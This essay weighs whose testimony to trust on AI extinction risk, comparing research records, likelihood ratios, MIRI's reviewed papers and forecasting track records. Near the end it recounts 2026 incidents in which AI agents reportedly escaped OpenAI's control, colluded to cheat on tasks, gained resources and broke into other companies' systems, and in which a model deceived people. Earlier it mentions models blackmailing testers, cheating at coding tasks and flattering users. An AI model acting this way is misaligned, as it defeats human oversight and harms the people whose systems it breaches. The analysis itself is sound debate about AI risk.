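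The case for ranking speakers by their research record depends on three premises: people who did outstanding research on neural networks understand them unusually well, people with that understanding are more likely to be right about extinction, and Yudkowsky and Soares lack it. If all three are true, listeners should give Yudkowsky and Soares less weight than Hinton or Bengio.

The premise about outstanding research is fairly well supported. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun kept working on neural networks when most AI researchers thought the approach was a dead end. They turned out to be right, which suggests good judgement as well as technical skill. The premise about Yudkowsky and Soares is true if it refers to hands-on experience, but nobody has measured how well they understand the technology without it.

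A strong record in neural network research doesn't show who is right about whether AI could cause human extinction, because LeCun has a record comparable to Hinton's and Bengio's and reaches the opposite conclusion.

Hinton told CBS News in April 2025 that he saw a 10 to 20% chance of AI eventually taking control from humans. That August he said he did not know, technically, how to give AI the maternal instincts he recommends.

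Bengio told the Wall Street Journal in October 2025 that even a 1% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. Earlier that year he had founded LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build an AI which explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. In January 2026 he told Fortune that this work had made him considerably more optimistic. (Both he and Hinton, along with Russell, signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support. That is much nearer to MIRI's policy than the 2023 sentence was.)

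LeCun thinks that large language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, and he left Meta at the end of 2025 to start AMI Labs, a company that pursues a different approach. In 2024 he told the Wall Street Journal that talk of AI threatening humanity's existence was "complete B.S." When Hinton made his suggestion about maternal instincts, LeCun replied on LinkedIn that it was a simplified version of what he had been proposing for years. His proposal is to build AI systems that can act only to complete the objectives people give them, within fixed guardrails that include submission to humans and empathy.

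Hinton and LeCun have roughly the same remedy in mind, but they disagree about whether anyone knows how to apply it and how soon it will be needed. The Turing Award recognised work on questions such as how a network learns from its errors, which neither disagreement is about. LeCun is confident that engineers can fix an AI's objectives in its design, but no prize committee has examined whether that would hold for a system cleverer than its designers.

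In Goldman's strong sense, an expert on a subject has mostly true beliefs about its main questions. Someone who knows all the evidence and all the rival opinions but gets those questions largely wrong is an expert only in a weaker sense. Hinton and LeCun disagree about extinction, so at most one of them can be an expert on that question in the strong sense, and their joint award doesn't show which.

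A deep-learning research record can still defend a view against the charge of ignorance. If someone says that only people ignorant of neural networks believe AI could cause human extinction, Hinton and Bengio are counterexamples. LeCun would be one if someone from MIRI were to say that everyone who really understands the technology is afraid of it. Showing that a view is correct takes other evidence. A listener who ignores Yudkowsky because he has no deep-learning record, but believes LeCun because he has one, still has to explain why Hinton, who also has one, is wrong.

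### How much a warning is worth

Probability theory offers another way to compare speakers, one that doesn't rely on credentials. A warning is evidence of danger only to the extent that the speaker would be more likely to give it if there were danger than if there were none. The ratio of these two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, determines how much a listener should revise their opinion.

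Suppose that before hearing anyone, a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that superintelligence would be catastrophic, or odds of 1 to 9. One speaker would warn of the danger in 60% of cases where it is real and in 20% of cases where it is not. The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 20, or 3. A warning from this speaker therefore multiplies the listener's odds by 3, giving 3 to 9, which raises the probability to 25%.

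Another speaker warns much more readily, in 95% of cases where the danger is real and 80% of cases where it is not. This speaker misses fewer real dangers, but the likelihood ratio is only about 1.19, so a warning raises the listener's probability of danger from 10% to about 12%. The listener discounts the warning heavily because the speaker warns so readily, whatever degrees the speaker has, and the same discount would apply to a Nobel laureate with the same record.

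The numbers are invented, and nobody knows the true ones for anyone in this debate. But the example illustrates the complaint that Yudkowsky's conclusion stayed the same when the technology changed. A listener might reasonably infer that he would warn people about AI almost regardless of the facts, though he held the opposite view when he founded MIRI.

Hinton and Bengio probably did well by this standard when they first spoke out, because both had worked on neural networks for decades without saying that their work might end in extinction. A warning from someone who has gone so long without giving one is more informative than another from someone who gives them every year. That is a fact about their past silence, though a listener who didn't know who they were would hardly have noticed it. (Hinton is not a cautious forecaster in general, as his failed prediction about radiologists shows,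 so the listener should not put his rate of false alarms too low.)

The same calculation applies to reassurance. If the speaker who warns readily examined the danger and said there was none, the probability of danger would fall from 10% to under 3%. The same statement from the more selective speaker would lower it only to about 5%. So if Yudkowsky said superintelligence was safe, that would be much stronger evidence than his next warning. LeCun's reassurances, like Yudkowsky's warnings, are weak evidence. If he would give one in 90% of cases without danger and 70% of cases with it, hearing one should lower the listener's probability only from 10% to about 8%.

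### Witnesses who share their reasons

MIRI's supporters often point to the number of eminent people who share its fears. Goldman shows why such numbers can mislead. If a thousand followers believe whatever their guru believes, their agreement adds no evidence beyond his own opinion, even if he is usually right and they are therefore usually right too.

He works this out with the same likelihood ratios. Once a listener has heard one speaker's warning, the value of a second depends on this quantity:

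(chance that the second speaker warns, given that the first has warned and the danger is real) ÷ (chance that the second speaker warns, given that the first has warned and the danger is not real)

If the ratio is 1, the second warning adds no evidence. This can happen even when the second speaker repeats the first speaker's opinion only 40% of the time, as long as the rate is 40% whether the opinion is true or false.

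The selective speaker's warning in the earlier example raised the probability to 25%. A second speaker with the same habits who reached a conclusion independently would also have a ratio of 3 and would raise it to 50%. Suppose instead that the second speaker has read the first one's work and finds it mostly convincing. After the first warning, this speaker would also warn 90% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it were not. The ratio is then 1.5, and the probability rises only to 33%.

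Soares is Yudkowsky's colleague and co-author, so he looks more like a partly dependent witness. His agreement adds evidence only to the extent that he would have noticed if Yudkowsky's argument were wrong. Goldman allows that people who learn a conclusion from someone else still add evidence if they look for objections the first person never considered and find that those objections fail.

Hinton and Bengio are more independent of MIRI, but not entirely. Hinton has said he changed his mind because of work on low-power computing late in his time at Google, which persuaded him that digital networks can share what they learn far more efficiently than people can. Bengio has said that ChatGPT made him reconsider. But both also argue that an AI would seek control because control helps with almost any goal, an argument MIRI's readers knew many years earlier. For someone who has already heard that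 argument from Yudkowsky, their agreement with it is a check on his reasoning. That is weaker evidence than a new observation, but it may still count for a good deal because both were well placed to find a mistake.

The same calculation can include LeCun's dissent. Suppose each of the three laureates is only slightly reliable on this question, warning in 60% of cases where the danger is real and 40% where it is not, and that they judge independently. Hinton's and Bengio's warnings would together raise the listener's estimate from 10% to 20%, and LeCun's dismissal would lower it to about 14%. That is a small change for the opinions of three of the most distinguished people in the field, and it should be smaller still if Hinton and Bengio influenced each other. The result depends heavily on the assumed 60%, and a listener can infer little about that number from the Turing Award.

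### When an argument can replace its author

In his 2007 essay *Argument Screens Off Authority*, Yudkowsky considers how much a speaker's standing should matter. He imagines a famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent who each make a surprising statement about rocks. If neither gives reasons, it makes sense to believe the geologist and doubt the boy. But if both give equally good technical arguments, and the references check out, the geologist keeps at best a minor advantage.

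He explains this with a sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night and makes the pavement slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who knows the sprinkler is on should put it at 90%, whether or not they also know it is night. Night affects the pavement only by making the sprinkler more likely to be running, so it becomes irrelevant once we know the sprinkler is on. Statisticians say that the sprinkler "screens off" the night.

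Expert opinion works similarly, in Yudkowsky's view. The truth of a claim tends to produce good arguments for it, and good arguments tend to convince experts. An expert's belief is therefore a sign that good arguments exist. For someone who already has the arguments, the sign adds nothing:

P(truth | argument, expert's belief) = P(truth | argument)

If this applied fully to the warning about superintelligence, it would be a mistake to discount advocates' credibility because they no longer do technical work. A listener would judge MIRI's case on its merits, regardless of who wrote it. LeCun's dismissal would matter only for the reasons he gives, and the signatures on the 2023 statement would be irrelevant.

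But Yudkowsky says this holds only if the listener knows enough to understand the technical arguments. Otherwise they are "just impressive noises", and how far to believe them depends a great deal on who is making them. Goldman similarly separates claims that a novice can check from those that only a specialist can. When Soares says that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, a lawmaker can test this against a few goals, so it does not matter whether Soares or Hinton says it. But very few lawmakers can check a claim that a training method has changed a model's behaviour and left its goals intact, so the rest have to decide whether to believe Soares when he makes it.

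The hardest case is a listener who seems to follow the argument but doesn't. The warning uses ordinary words, such as "goal" and "want", and every step can sound reasonable to someone who doesn't know which one a specialist would attack. That listener may feel entitled to ignore authority just when it would be most useful.

Yudkowsky also accepts that even a competent listener can't completely eliminate the influence of authority. Better authorities are more likely to know of evidence against a claim, and a listener can't tell what someone missed by hearing the evidence they considered. Collier's complaint that Yudkowsky's 2025 book leaves out the techniques that followed the Sydney episode illustrates this problem. Experience also gives people intuitions about the strength of an inference that others can't reproduce. Comparing himself with E. T. Jaynes, a physicist and a leading figure in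 probability theory, Yudkowsky wrote that "fifty additional years of experience should not count for literally zero influence." He thought the advantage was slight and that strong arguments could easily overcome it, and he mentioned having found a small error in one of Jaynes's books. But nobody can yet settle what a superintelligence would want by working it out on paper, as two people can with an error in algebra.

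### What specialists made of MIRI's research

The closest thing to a specialist assessment of MIRI's technical record dates from 2016, when Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk and is now called Coefficient Giving, was deciding how much money to give the institute. The foundation found MIRI's research unusually difficult to judge. MIRI submitted five recent results that it considered noteworthy, somewhat favoring work by newer staff at the foundation's request. All five were in agent foundations, MIRI's theoretical work on reasoning and decision-making.

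Four technical advisers helped assess them: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. The foundation also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. One of its staff spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the work might make AI safer. The advisers and staff then met for a day to compare their views.

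Reviewers' opinions of individual papers varied widely in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). One paper described software that lets a formal proof system reason about its own proofs. Its outside reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately, and called the results an important milestone. Another paper was about making predictions when the correct answers arrive after increasingly long delays. One reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive its main results "in a day or two". A second reviewer thought an expert might need a couple of weeks, and found several errors in the proofs that were probably fixable.

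A third paper proposed a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or refuted. A reviewer objected that the method would take impossibly long to run and that the paper never discussed this. The reviewer had also glanced at a few other MIRI papers, and wrote that their authors were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities". The reviewer warned readers not to put much weight on such a quick look.

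Overall, the reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy inferred from the advisers' discussion that the total was about what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers also strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within twenty years. The foundation also worried that MIRI's staff, except for one recent recruit, had very little hands-on experience of machine learning. It considered giving $1.5 million a year but gave $500,000. MIRI (2016) announced the grant as its largest to date.

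In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) published forecasts he had made before the reviews. He gave a 60% chance that an outside reviewer would find the paper on mathematical probabilities middling, with 20% each for good and bad. Afterwards he agreed that neither that paper nor the one on delayed answers was very compelling alone. They interested MIRI because simple methods for achieving the two papers' aims seemed incompatible, and the effort to combine them had led to a much better result. Yudkowsky, also writing before the reviews, argued that the ideas most useful for safety would have simple cores, which would seem obvious to any reviewer who had not struggled with the problem for years.

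Open Philanthropy reported that MIRI had said a lukewarm reception was likely whether or not it had made substantial progress. That forecast was honest and reasonably accurate, but it does little to defend the research. Reviewers would probably be lukewarm about deep work they didn't understand, and certainly about mediocre work, so their reaction can hardly favour either explanation.

The better result was "logical induction", a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical claims that have not yet been proved. Open Philanthropy (2017) obtained a very positive review of it from a researcher interested in AI safety who was generally regarded as outstanding by the machine-learning community. It had not previously found anyone of that standing who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. Largely because of this review, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years.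 On balance, its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical that the research was valuable, but it was now more confident that the work had a real chance of proving extremely valuable.

Of the dozen or so specialists who reviewed MIRI's work, one was enthusiastic and most of the others were not. That is a modest record, but people who say that MIRI's leaders never did serious technical work are wrong. The reviews cover only theory from 2015 and 2016, much of it by staff other than Soares and Yudkowsky, and nobody asked the reviewers whether superintelligence would be fatal.

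The foundation thought much better of MIRI's judgment about the danger than of the papers. It believed MIRI was among the first to set out the alignment problem in detail, as early as 2001, when very few others were paying attention. Its advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that MIRI deserved some support for that alone. Amodei, one of the four advisers, signed the extinction statement in 2023, seven years after the foundation's review.

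## What past forecasts show about whom to believe

Open Philanthropy needed about a dozen specialists and a day-long meeting to judge MIRI's papers. A dated forecast is much easier to judge, because once the date has passed anyone can see whether the event happened. A good forecasting record could therefore substitute for a research record, and forecasting is one of the few things at which someone without a degree might beat a Turing Award winner.

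From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on long-term risks to humanity with 169 participants. Some were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts, and others were specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute found the two groups about equally accurate overall.

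Superforecasters did less well on AI. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants expected too little progress, and that the superforecasters were furthest off. Language models scored much higher than expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. A good general forecasting record therefore seems to be a weaker guide on AI than on other subjects, and listeners would do better to look at people's past predictions about AI.

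### What counts as a record

The pseudonymous forecaster Jotto999 set out the usual standard in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022). People who want credit as forecasters should publish their forecasts in advance, word them so that everyone can agree on whether the event happened, attach probabilities, and make enough of them to rule out luck and selective memory. Jotto999 imagines a financial pundit who keeps warning of a recession, says nobody can know when one will come, and takes credit every time share prices fall. No outcome could prove this pundit wrong, so being right is not evidence of forecasting skill.

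Jotto999 was criticizing Yudkowsky, who does badly by this standard. Yudkowsky has written that he avoids turning his intuitions about timing into probabilities because he fears the numbers would be worse than the intuitions. He may be right about that, but others can't score intuitions he doesn't share.

One of Yudkowsky's defenders objected that the standard is too narrow, since Linus Pauling's claims about vitamin C surely tell us something about his judgement even though he never gave probabilities for them. The objection is reasonable, but if Yudkowsky's early warnings about AI count without probabilities, so do his vague predictions that turned out badly.

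### Garfinkel's case against deferring to Yudkowsky

Ben Garfinkel, who researches AI governance, collected some of those predictions in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). Yudkowsky had just published an essay suggesting that humanity was almost certain to die and could only hope to do so with dignity. Garfinkel thought the essay contained few new arguments and had alarmed people mainly because Yudkowsky wrote it.

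He considered two episodes fairly clear-cut. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010", and thought it would destroy humanity unless superintelligence came first. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. His institute also announced Flare, a new programming language for the purpose, which it expected to solve problems no other language realistically could.

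Garfinkel called three other episodes more disputable. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky expected a small team with modest computing power to write an AI that could rewrite its own code, and he imagined the economy then growing by many orders of magnitude in a very short time. Progress since then has required enormous amounts of computing power and data, which fits Hanson's side better. Hanson was wrong too, having praised Cyc, a project to write out common sense by hand. By the early 2010s Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at around 50%, which Garfinkel thought was much higher than Yudkowsky's arguments at the time justified. Yudkowsky later relied heavily on "coherence arguments", which use the mathematics of rational choice to predict how a powerful AI would behave. Several researchers think these arguments imply very little about real systems.

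Garfinkel's last complaint was that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken these mistakes into account when forecasting. He concluded that people should defer to Yudkowsky on the size of the risk no more than they would to anyone else who is smart and has thought about it for a long time. Still, Garfinkel put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a few per cent, which he considered extremely high. He also thought some people were too dismissive of Yudkowsky because he lacked traditional credentials.

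Many readers objected to the choice of examples. Garfinkel himself had called them "cherry-picked" and said that a fuller survey would surely look better. Critics replied that admitting the bias did not remove it. Both clear misses date from Yudkowsky's late teens or early twenties, and he tells readers on his website to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person. The passage about building AI by 2010 described the date as "only a guess". Yudkowsky still holds the views behind the more disputable examples, so calling them errors assumes that Garfinkel is right about them.

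One critic compared Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast to a foolish school essay. Garfinkel rejected the comparison because few 20-year-olds decide that a new technology will soon kill everyone and then devote years of their lives to preventing it. He also seems right that the forecast closely resembles what Yudkowsky says about AI now. But a list of failed forecasts can't show how often Yudkowsky is wrong, because nobody has counted all his forecasts. Garfinkel later conceded that his post had not done enough to support its main claim, though he still thought the examples suggested a strong bias toward dramatic and overconfident predictions.

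The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but argued that people who open up a new subject will always get some things wrong, and that others look better partly because they never made big claims. He thought deferring to someone like Yudkowsky was mainly useful for learning which ideas deserve attention, not for copying his probabilities.

Garfinkel replied that having an important idea first and judging its probability well are different abilities. The first person to take seriously the theory that covid escaped from a laboratory isn't necessarily the best judge today of whether it did. Another participant showed why the probability of AI killing everyone matters when choosing between funding work on AI and work on engineered pandemics. Preventing a pandemic from wiping out humanity matters in the long run only if AI doesn't wipe it out anyway.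 A 50% chance that AI kills everyone therefore halves the value of the pandemic work, a 95% chance divides it by 20, and a 99.99% chance divides it by 10,000.

This exchange suggests that how much to discount Yudkowsky's views depends on the decision. A senator deciding whether to hold a hearing on extinction from AI mainly needs to know whether the idea deserves attention, and Yudkowsky's record on that sort of question is good, since he took the danger seriously long before most scientists did. If the senator is deciding whether to shut down an industry, the probability of extinction matters much more, and Yudkowsky's past confidence is a reason to put it some way below his own figure.

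### The Olympiad forecast

Yudkowsky's best-documented forecasting success came in a disagreement with Paul Christiano, one of the four advisers who had assessed MIRI's papers for Open Philanthropy. In November 2021 they discussed whether an AI would win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. At the time, forecasters on the site Metaculus put the chance of an AI meeting a related, slightly stricter challenge at about 8%.

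In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano recorded his and Yudkowsky's predictions about whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano gave an 8% chance of gold in at least one of the four contests from 2022 to 2025, for an AI built before the contest and working under its time limits. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%". Christiano invited him to name a higher figure if he wanted more credit for being right, and eventually treated the forecast as 16%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind performed at gold-medal level, and Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won.

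A Brier score measures how far a forecast was from what happened. It is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. For Yudkowsky the calculation is (0.16 − 1)², or about 0.71.

| Forecaster | Probability of gold | Score given that AI won gold | Score if it had not |
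|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 | 0.01 |

Yudkowsky did better, but neither man did well, because both thought the event unlikely and it happened. Someone who knew nothing about AI or mathematics and said 50% would have scored 0.25, better than either of them.

Christiano had proposed a different scoring method, which weighted each forecaster by the probability he had given to the actual outcome. Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had, so a listener who had trusted them equally should afterwards give Yudkowsky twice the weight. Without a gold medal, Christiano's relative weight would have risen by only about a tenth. This method applies the previous section's likelihood ratios to forecasters instead of warnings. But Christiano soon moved the proposal to a footnote because neither of them had thought carefully about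 the question, and he called his own forecast a test of an intuition about "a field I haven't ever worked in". One commenter thought doubling was far too much and suggested a 5% increase.

Christiano also wrote in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a very sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. He said he would change his mind less if the AI won gold without solving the hardest problem. He gave AI a 4% chance of solving that problem. In 2025, both systems won gold without it, solving five of the six problems and missing the last.

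Another commenter sided with Yudkowsky and believed that most people working in deep learning would put the chance even higher than 16%. If so, the episode is weaker evidence that an outsider can out-predict the field, because ordinary practitioners would have forecast better than both Yudkowsky and the eminent alignment researcher he beat. Yudkowsky has also praised the forecasts of people who build AI. He credits DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis with predicting that deep learning would work at all, and Amodei with predicting that simply making networks larger would lead to systems like GPT-3.

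### Hinton on radiologists and LeCun on language models

Hinton made his best-known forecast at a conference in Toronto in November 2016. He advised people to stop training radiologists, saying it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though it might take ten. Five years later hospitals still needed radiologists. In 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only the reading of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

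Hinton gave no probability. If "completely obvious" means 95%, his five-year forecast has a Brier score of about 0.90, worse than either score in the Olympiad dispute. The ten-year deadline passed in November 2026. Whether that forecast failed depends on what "do better" means, because a program can beat a radiologist at finding a tumour on a scan without being able to do the rest of the job. Hinton was 68 and discussing an application of his own invention, while Yudkowsky was about 20 when he made his nanotechnology forecast.

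LeCun has underestimated language models. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no text explains what happens to an object on a table when someone pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" trained only on text would never learn it. Within about a year, language models were answering such questions correctly.

In 2023 LeCun offered a more formal argument. A language model writes one piece of text at a time, and he supposed that each piece has some probability *e* of taking the answer off course. The chance that an answer *n* pieces long is still correct is then:

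P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each piece of an answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, an answer of 100 pieces has a 37% chance of being right, and one of 1,000 pieces has about a 1 in 23,000 chance. The algebra is correct, but the formula assumes that errors are independent and that a model can never recover from one. Models have since learned to check and correct their work. The systems that won gold in 2025 wrote proofs far longer than such a calculation would seem to allow. LeCun could fairly answer that these systems do more than the plain text prediction he was criticising. His broader claim, that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, has no date, so nobody can score it.

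Hinton and LeCun have also been right about important things, including their long-held view that neural networks would work. In 2016 LeCun compared intelligence to a cake in which learning from unlabelled data was the bulk and learning from rewards only the cherry. This describes well how developers went on to build language models, with an enormous first stage of training on text. The examples here are also as hand-picked as Garfinkel's, so they can't show that eminent scientists forecast worse than Yudkowsky does. They do show that prize-winning researchers can be confidently wrong about what their research will lead to. Anyone who counts the nanotechnology forecast against Yudkowsky should also count the forecast about radiologists against Hinton.

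### Whether the case for doom makes predictions

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu made the more serious charge that the case for doom makes no predictions that could fail. They have an interest in the question, because they founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, and they begin by saying that critics accuse them of helping to destroy the world. They ask Yudkowsky and Soares for a theory that also makes testable predictions about the weaker systems that come first, not for an unfriendly superintelligence as proof.

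Barnett and colleagues find no evidence in Yudkowsky and Soares's book for its central claim, that training with current methods gives AIs alien preferences. The chapter that argues for this relies on a dialogue between two extraterrestrials and a series of vignettes about an invented company. The book's online supplement lists real cases, including models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated at programming tasks, flattered their users or praised Hitler. Yudkowsky and Soares say these are just what a theory of alien drives predicts. Barnett and colleagues reply that these behaviors are all distinctly human, as one might expect from systems trained on human writing.

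When models behave well, however, the supplement calls this weak evidence, because developers have trained them to appear friendly and many different goals could produce friendly behaviour. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be plotting to poison everyone, which is unreasonable without specific evidence of a plot. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not predict that AI with today's abilities would be so easy to make friendly, and then maintained that their theory had always been compatible with this.

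They also dispute the claim that humanity gets only one try. They expect AIs to pass through a stage where, like Microsoft, the AIs are too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but far too weak to take over the world, and they think people can notice and correct problems during that stage. As evidence, they cite the steady improvement in how well OpenAI's models follow instructions, from GPT-1 to GPT-5.

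The essay drew several replies when someone reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum. One commenter said that a logical argument is still an argument, and that there are good reasons to expect the dangerous behaviour to appear only in very capable systems. The same commenter complained that when researchers do produce the behaviour in an experiment, people dismiss the experiment as artificial. Another reader thought the dispute about alien drives was a distraction, because one human with superhuman intelligence and ordinary selfishness could be a disaster too. Someone else published an annotated copy, *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, to point out, line by line, what they saw as errors.

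The point about selfishness is a good one. "Human drives" can also accommodate almost any behaviour, since people have done almost everything from nursing strangers to organising massacres. The essay does discuss some behaviour that seems alien, in models' responses to strange prompts designed to make them misbehave, but Barnett and colleagues set it aside as unrepresentative of the conditions a superintelligence would face. So it is hard to say what model behaviour would count against their theory either.

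Still, their main complaint about Yudkowsky has support from Christiano, who worries about AI himself. While arranging the Olympiad forecast, the two men looked for an outcome that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he too could be surprised. They couldn't find a clear disagreement that would resolve "before the end of days". Yudkowsky did name several things he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within a four-year period before the world ends. But an observer would have to wait a long time to learn anything from these predictions.

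The warning can still be tested. Anyone who thinks almost every goal gives an AI a reason to gain resources should expect capable agents to seek access that nobody gave them, and to do so more as they improve. Someone could have written that prediction down in 2025 with a date and a percentage.

### The incidents of summer 2026

A year after Yudkowsky and Soares published their book, the retrospective *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 16 September 2026) recounted how AI agents at OpenAI had escaped the company's control in May, reached the internet, and by July were breaking into other companies' systems. In a similar incident, an Anthropic model deceived people outside the test it was taking part in. OpenAI gave no public explanation until the end of July, and in August outsiders learned that events had been much worse than the first announcements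 implied.

The retrospective relies partly on a description by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Over the summer, large groups of agents formed at OpenAI, each starting over after the previous one had been wiped out. The agents worked together to cheat on their tasks and gain resources and internet access. They also argued, chose leaders, and sometimes sacrificed themselves for others.

These events clearly support one part of the warning. MIRI had argued from general principles that AI agents would seek access and resources their makers never meant them to have, and in 2026 agents did so outside any experiment designed to provoke it. Eight months earlier, Barnett and colleagues had written that people rarely if ever catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, which remains true. But they had also said that the most plausible future risks are those with precedents in existing systems, and those precedents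 now include coordinated break-ins.

The incidents provide little support for the claim that values grow more alien with training. Groups that quarrel, choose leaders and make sacrifices for one another sound rather human. The incidents also did not test whether a superintelligence would defeat its makers, since these agents were not superintelligent and people were able to shut them down. OpenAI had a chance to learn from its mistake, as in the middle stage that Barnett and colleagues describe. However, a company must notice and admit its mistakes to learn from them, and OpenAI was slow to give a full account. A probability of extinction above 90% depends on what happens with much stronger systems, and the summer's incidents provide little evidence about that.

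It is also hard to say how much credit Yudkowsky and Soares deserve as forecasters. The longest story in their book is about an AI that secretly escapes from the company that made it, but they offered it as an illustration, without a date or a probability. Mechanize's founders gave no probability either. If Yudkowsky and Soares had given a 30% chance of such break-ins within a year, and Mechanize's founders 5%, the event would have multiplied a listener's odds in favour of Yudkowsky and Soares by six.

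Some people changed their minds anyway. In *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a forum user says they found Yudkowsky's arguments intellectually convincing in 2022, but then drifted toward more moderate views and were "distinctly underwhelmed" by the book. The summer's events made the danger feel real to them as the arguments had not.

### Forecasts that will come due

A few people have now committed to dates. *Consider chilling out in 2028* (Valentine, 2025) proposed that the AI safety community seriously reconsider its focus on doom if 2028 arrives and the situation feels basically as it did in June 2025. Valentine suspected that catastrophe would still seem imminent, as it had for years. The test is useful to have on record, although Valentine admitted to not knowing how to define "basically like it does today". Events since then, including those of summer 2026, have already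 made it less likely that 2028 will feel like June 2025.

Christiano has given a much shorter horizon. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he said in November 2026 that AI systems could potentially take over within six to twelve months, and he called for a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. Five years earlier, he had put the chance of an Olympiad gold medal at no more than 8%. Because he called a takeover possible rather than predicting one, a Brier score could not count his statement as wrong if nothing has happened by the end of 2027.

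Soares has been more definite. He told Gioino in October 2026 that humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left. That forecast has a date and a rough probability, and nobody will dispute whether the event occurred. But if he is right, nobody will be alive to credit him. If governments stop AI development as he wants, he could also reasonably credit the halt for people being alive in 2036.

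## How motives and personal cost affect trust

Nobody can check Soares's latest forecast until 2036, but listeners who can't judge his arguments may at least ask whether he means what he says. Trust in a speaker depends on competence (the ability to get an answer right) and honesty (the willingness to report it). An engineer at an AI company may know how dangerous a new model is but keep quiet to protect a salary, while a retired engineer may speak candidly about models that are three years out of date.

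Leaving technical work can make someone less competent and more honest. When Hinton left Google, he could no longer see its unreleased models, but he could also speak without worrying about how his words affected the company. A listener who asks only whether he still does research will overlook that freedom.

In the earlier arithmetic, a warning from a selective but honest speaker raised a listener's probability of danger from 10% to 25%. Someone who wanted only attention or money would give the warning whether or not the danger was real, so it would be worthless as evidence. A listener who doesn't know which kind of person is speaking should end up between 10% and 25%, and becoming certain that the speaker is honest would raise the probability only to 25%.

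| Chance that the speaker is honest | Probability of danger after the warning |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 50% | 13% |
| 83% | 18% |
| 100% | 25% |

A personal sacrifice is evidence that a researcher is sincere, but not that their judgement is good. If a researcher gave up a billion dollars to warn people about AI, listeners would have little reason to doubt the researcher's sincerity, but they would still need to assess the researcher's judgement.

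### What an insincere person would have given up

A sacrifice is evidence of sincerity if an insincere person would be unlikely to make it. Hinton's departure from Google is the most famous example in this debate. He left in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. He told the New York Times that he had once thought general AI was decades away but now expected it sooner.

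Hinton probably didn't sacrifice much money by leaving Google. He was 75, and even an insincere person in his position would have lost only a salary shortly before retiring. Casting doubt on the work that had made him famous may have been harder on his pride, and someone who cared mainly about his reputation would have had little reason to do it. But the warnings also brought him enormous attention, and they didn't stop him from winning a Nobel Prize the next year. His departure is most useful to listeners because it ended a conflict of interest, so they no longer have to wonder what he is leaving out for Google's sake.

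Soares said on a podcast that he has not paid into his 401(k), a tax-favoured American retirement account, for about ten years. In principle this is an ideal costly signal, because only someone who privately expected to grow old would expect to lose money by it. If Soares is right about AI, he won't live to spend the savings.

Skipping retirement contributions costs little, though, and is hard to verify. An insincere person who skipped $10,000 a year for ten years would have given up an account now worth about $138,000, assuming 7% annual growth. But they would have had the $100,000 to spend, or could have quietly invested it elsewhere. Soares probably gave up far more when he left Google for a nonprofit in 2014, and anyone can verify that he did.

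Coxon, who was 27, bore a more obvious financial cost when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he explained that Anthropic's employees must stay six months to keep their shares. He left after four. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. An insincere person who wanted attention could have waited two more months, kept the shares and published the same letter, and the company might have gone public by then. Coxon also said he was leaving the industry, which probably meant giving up a lot of future pay.

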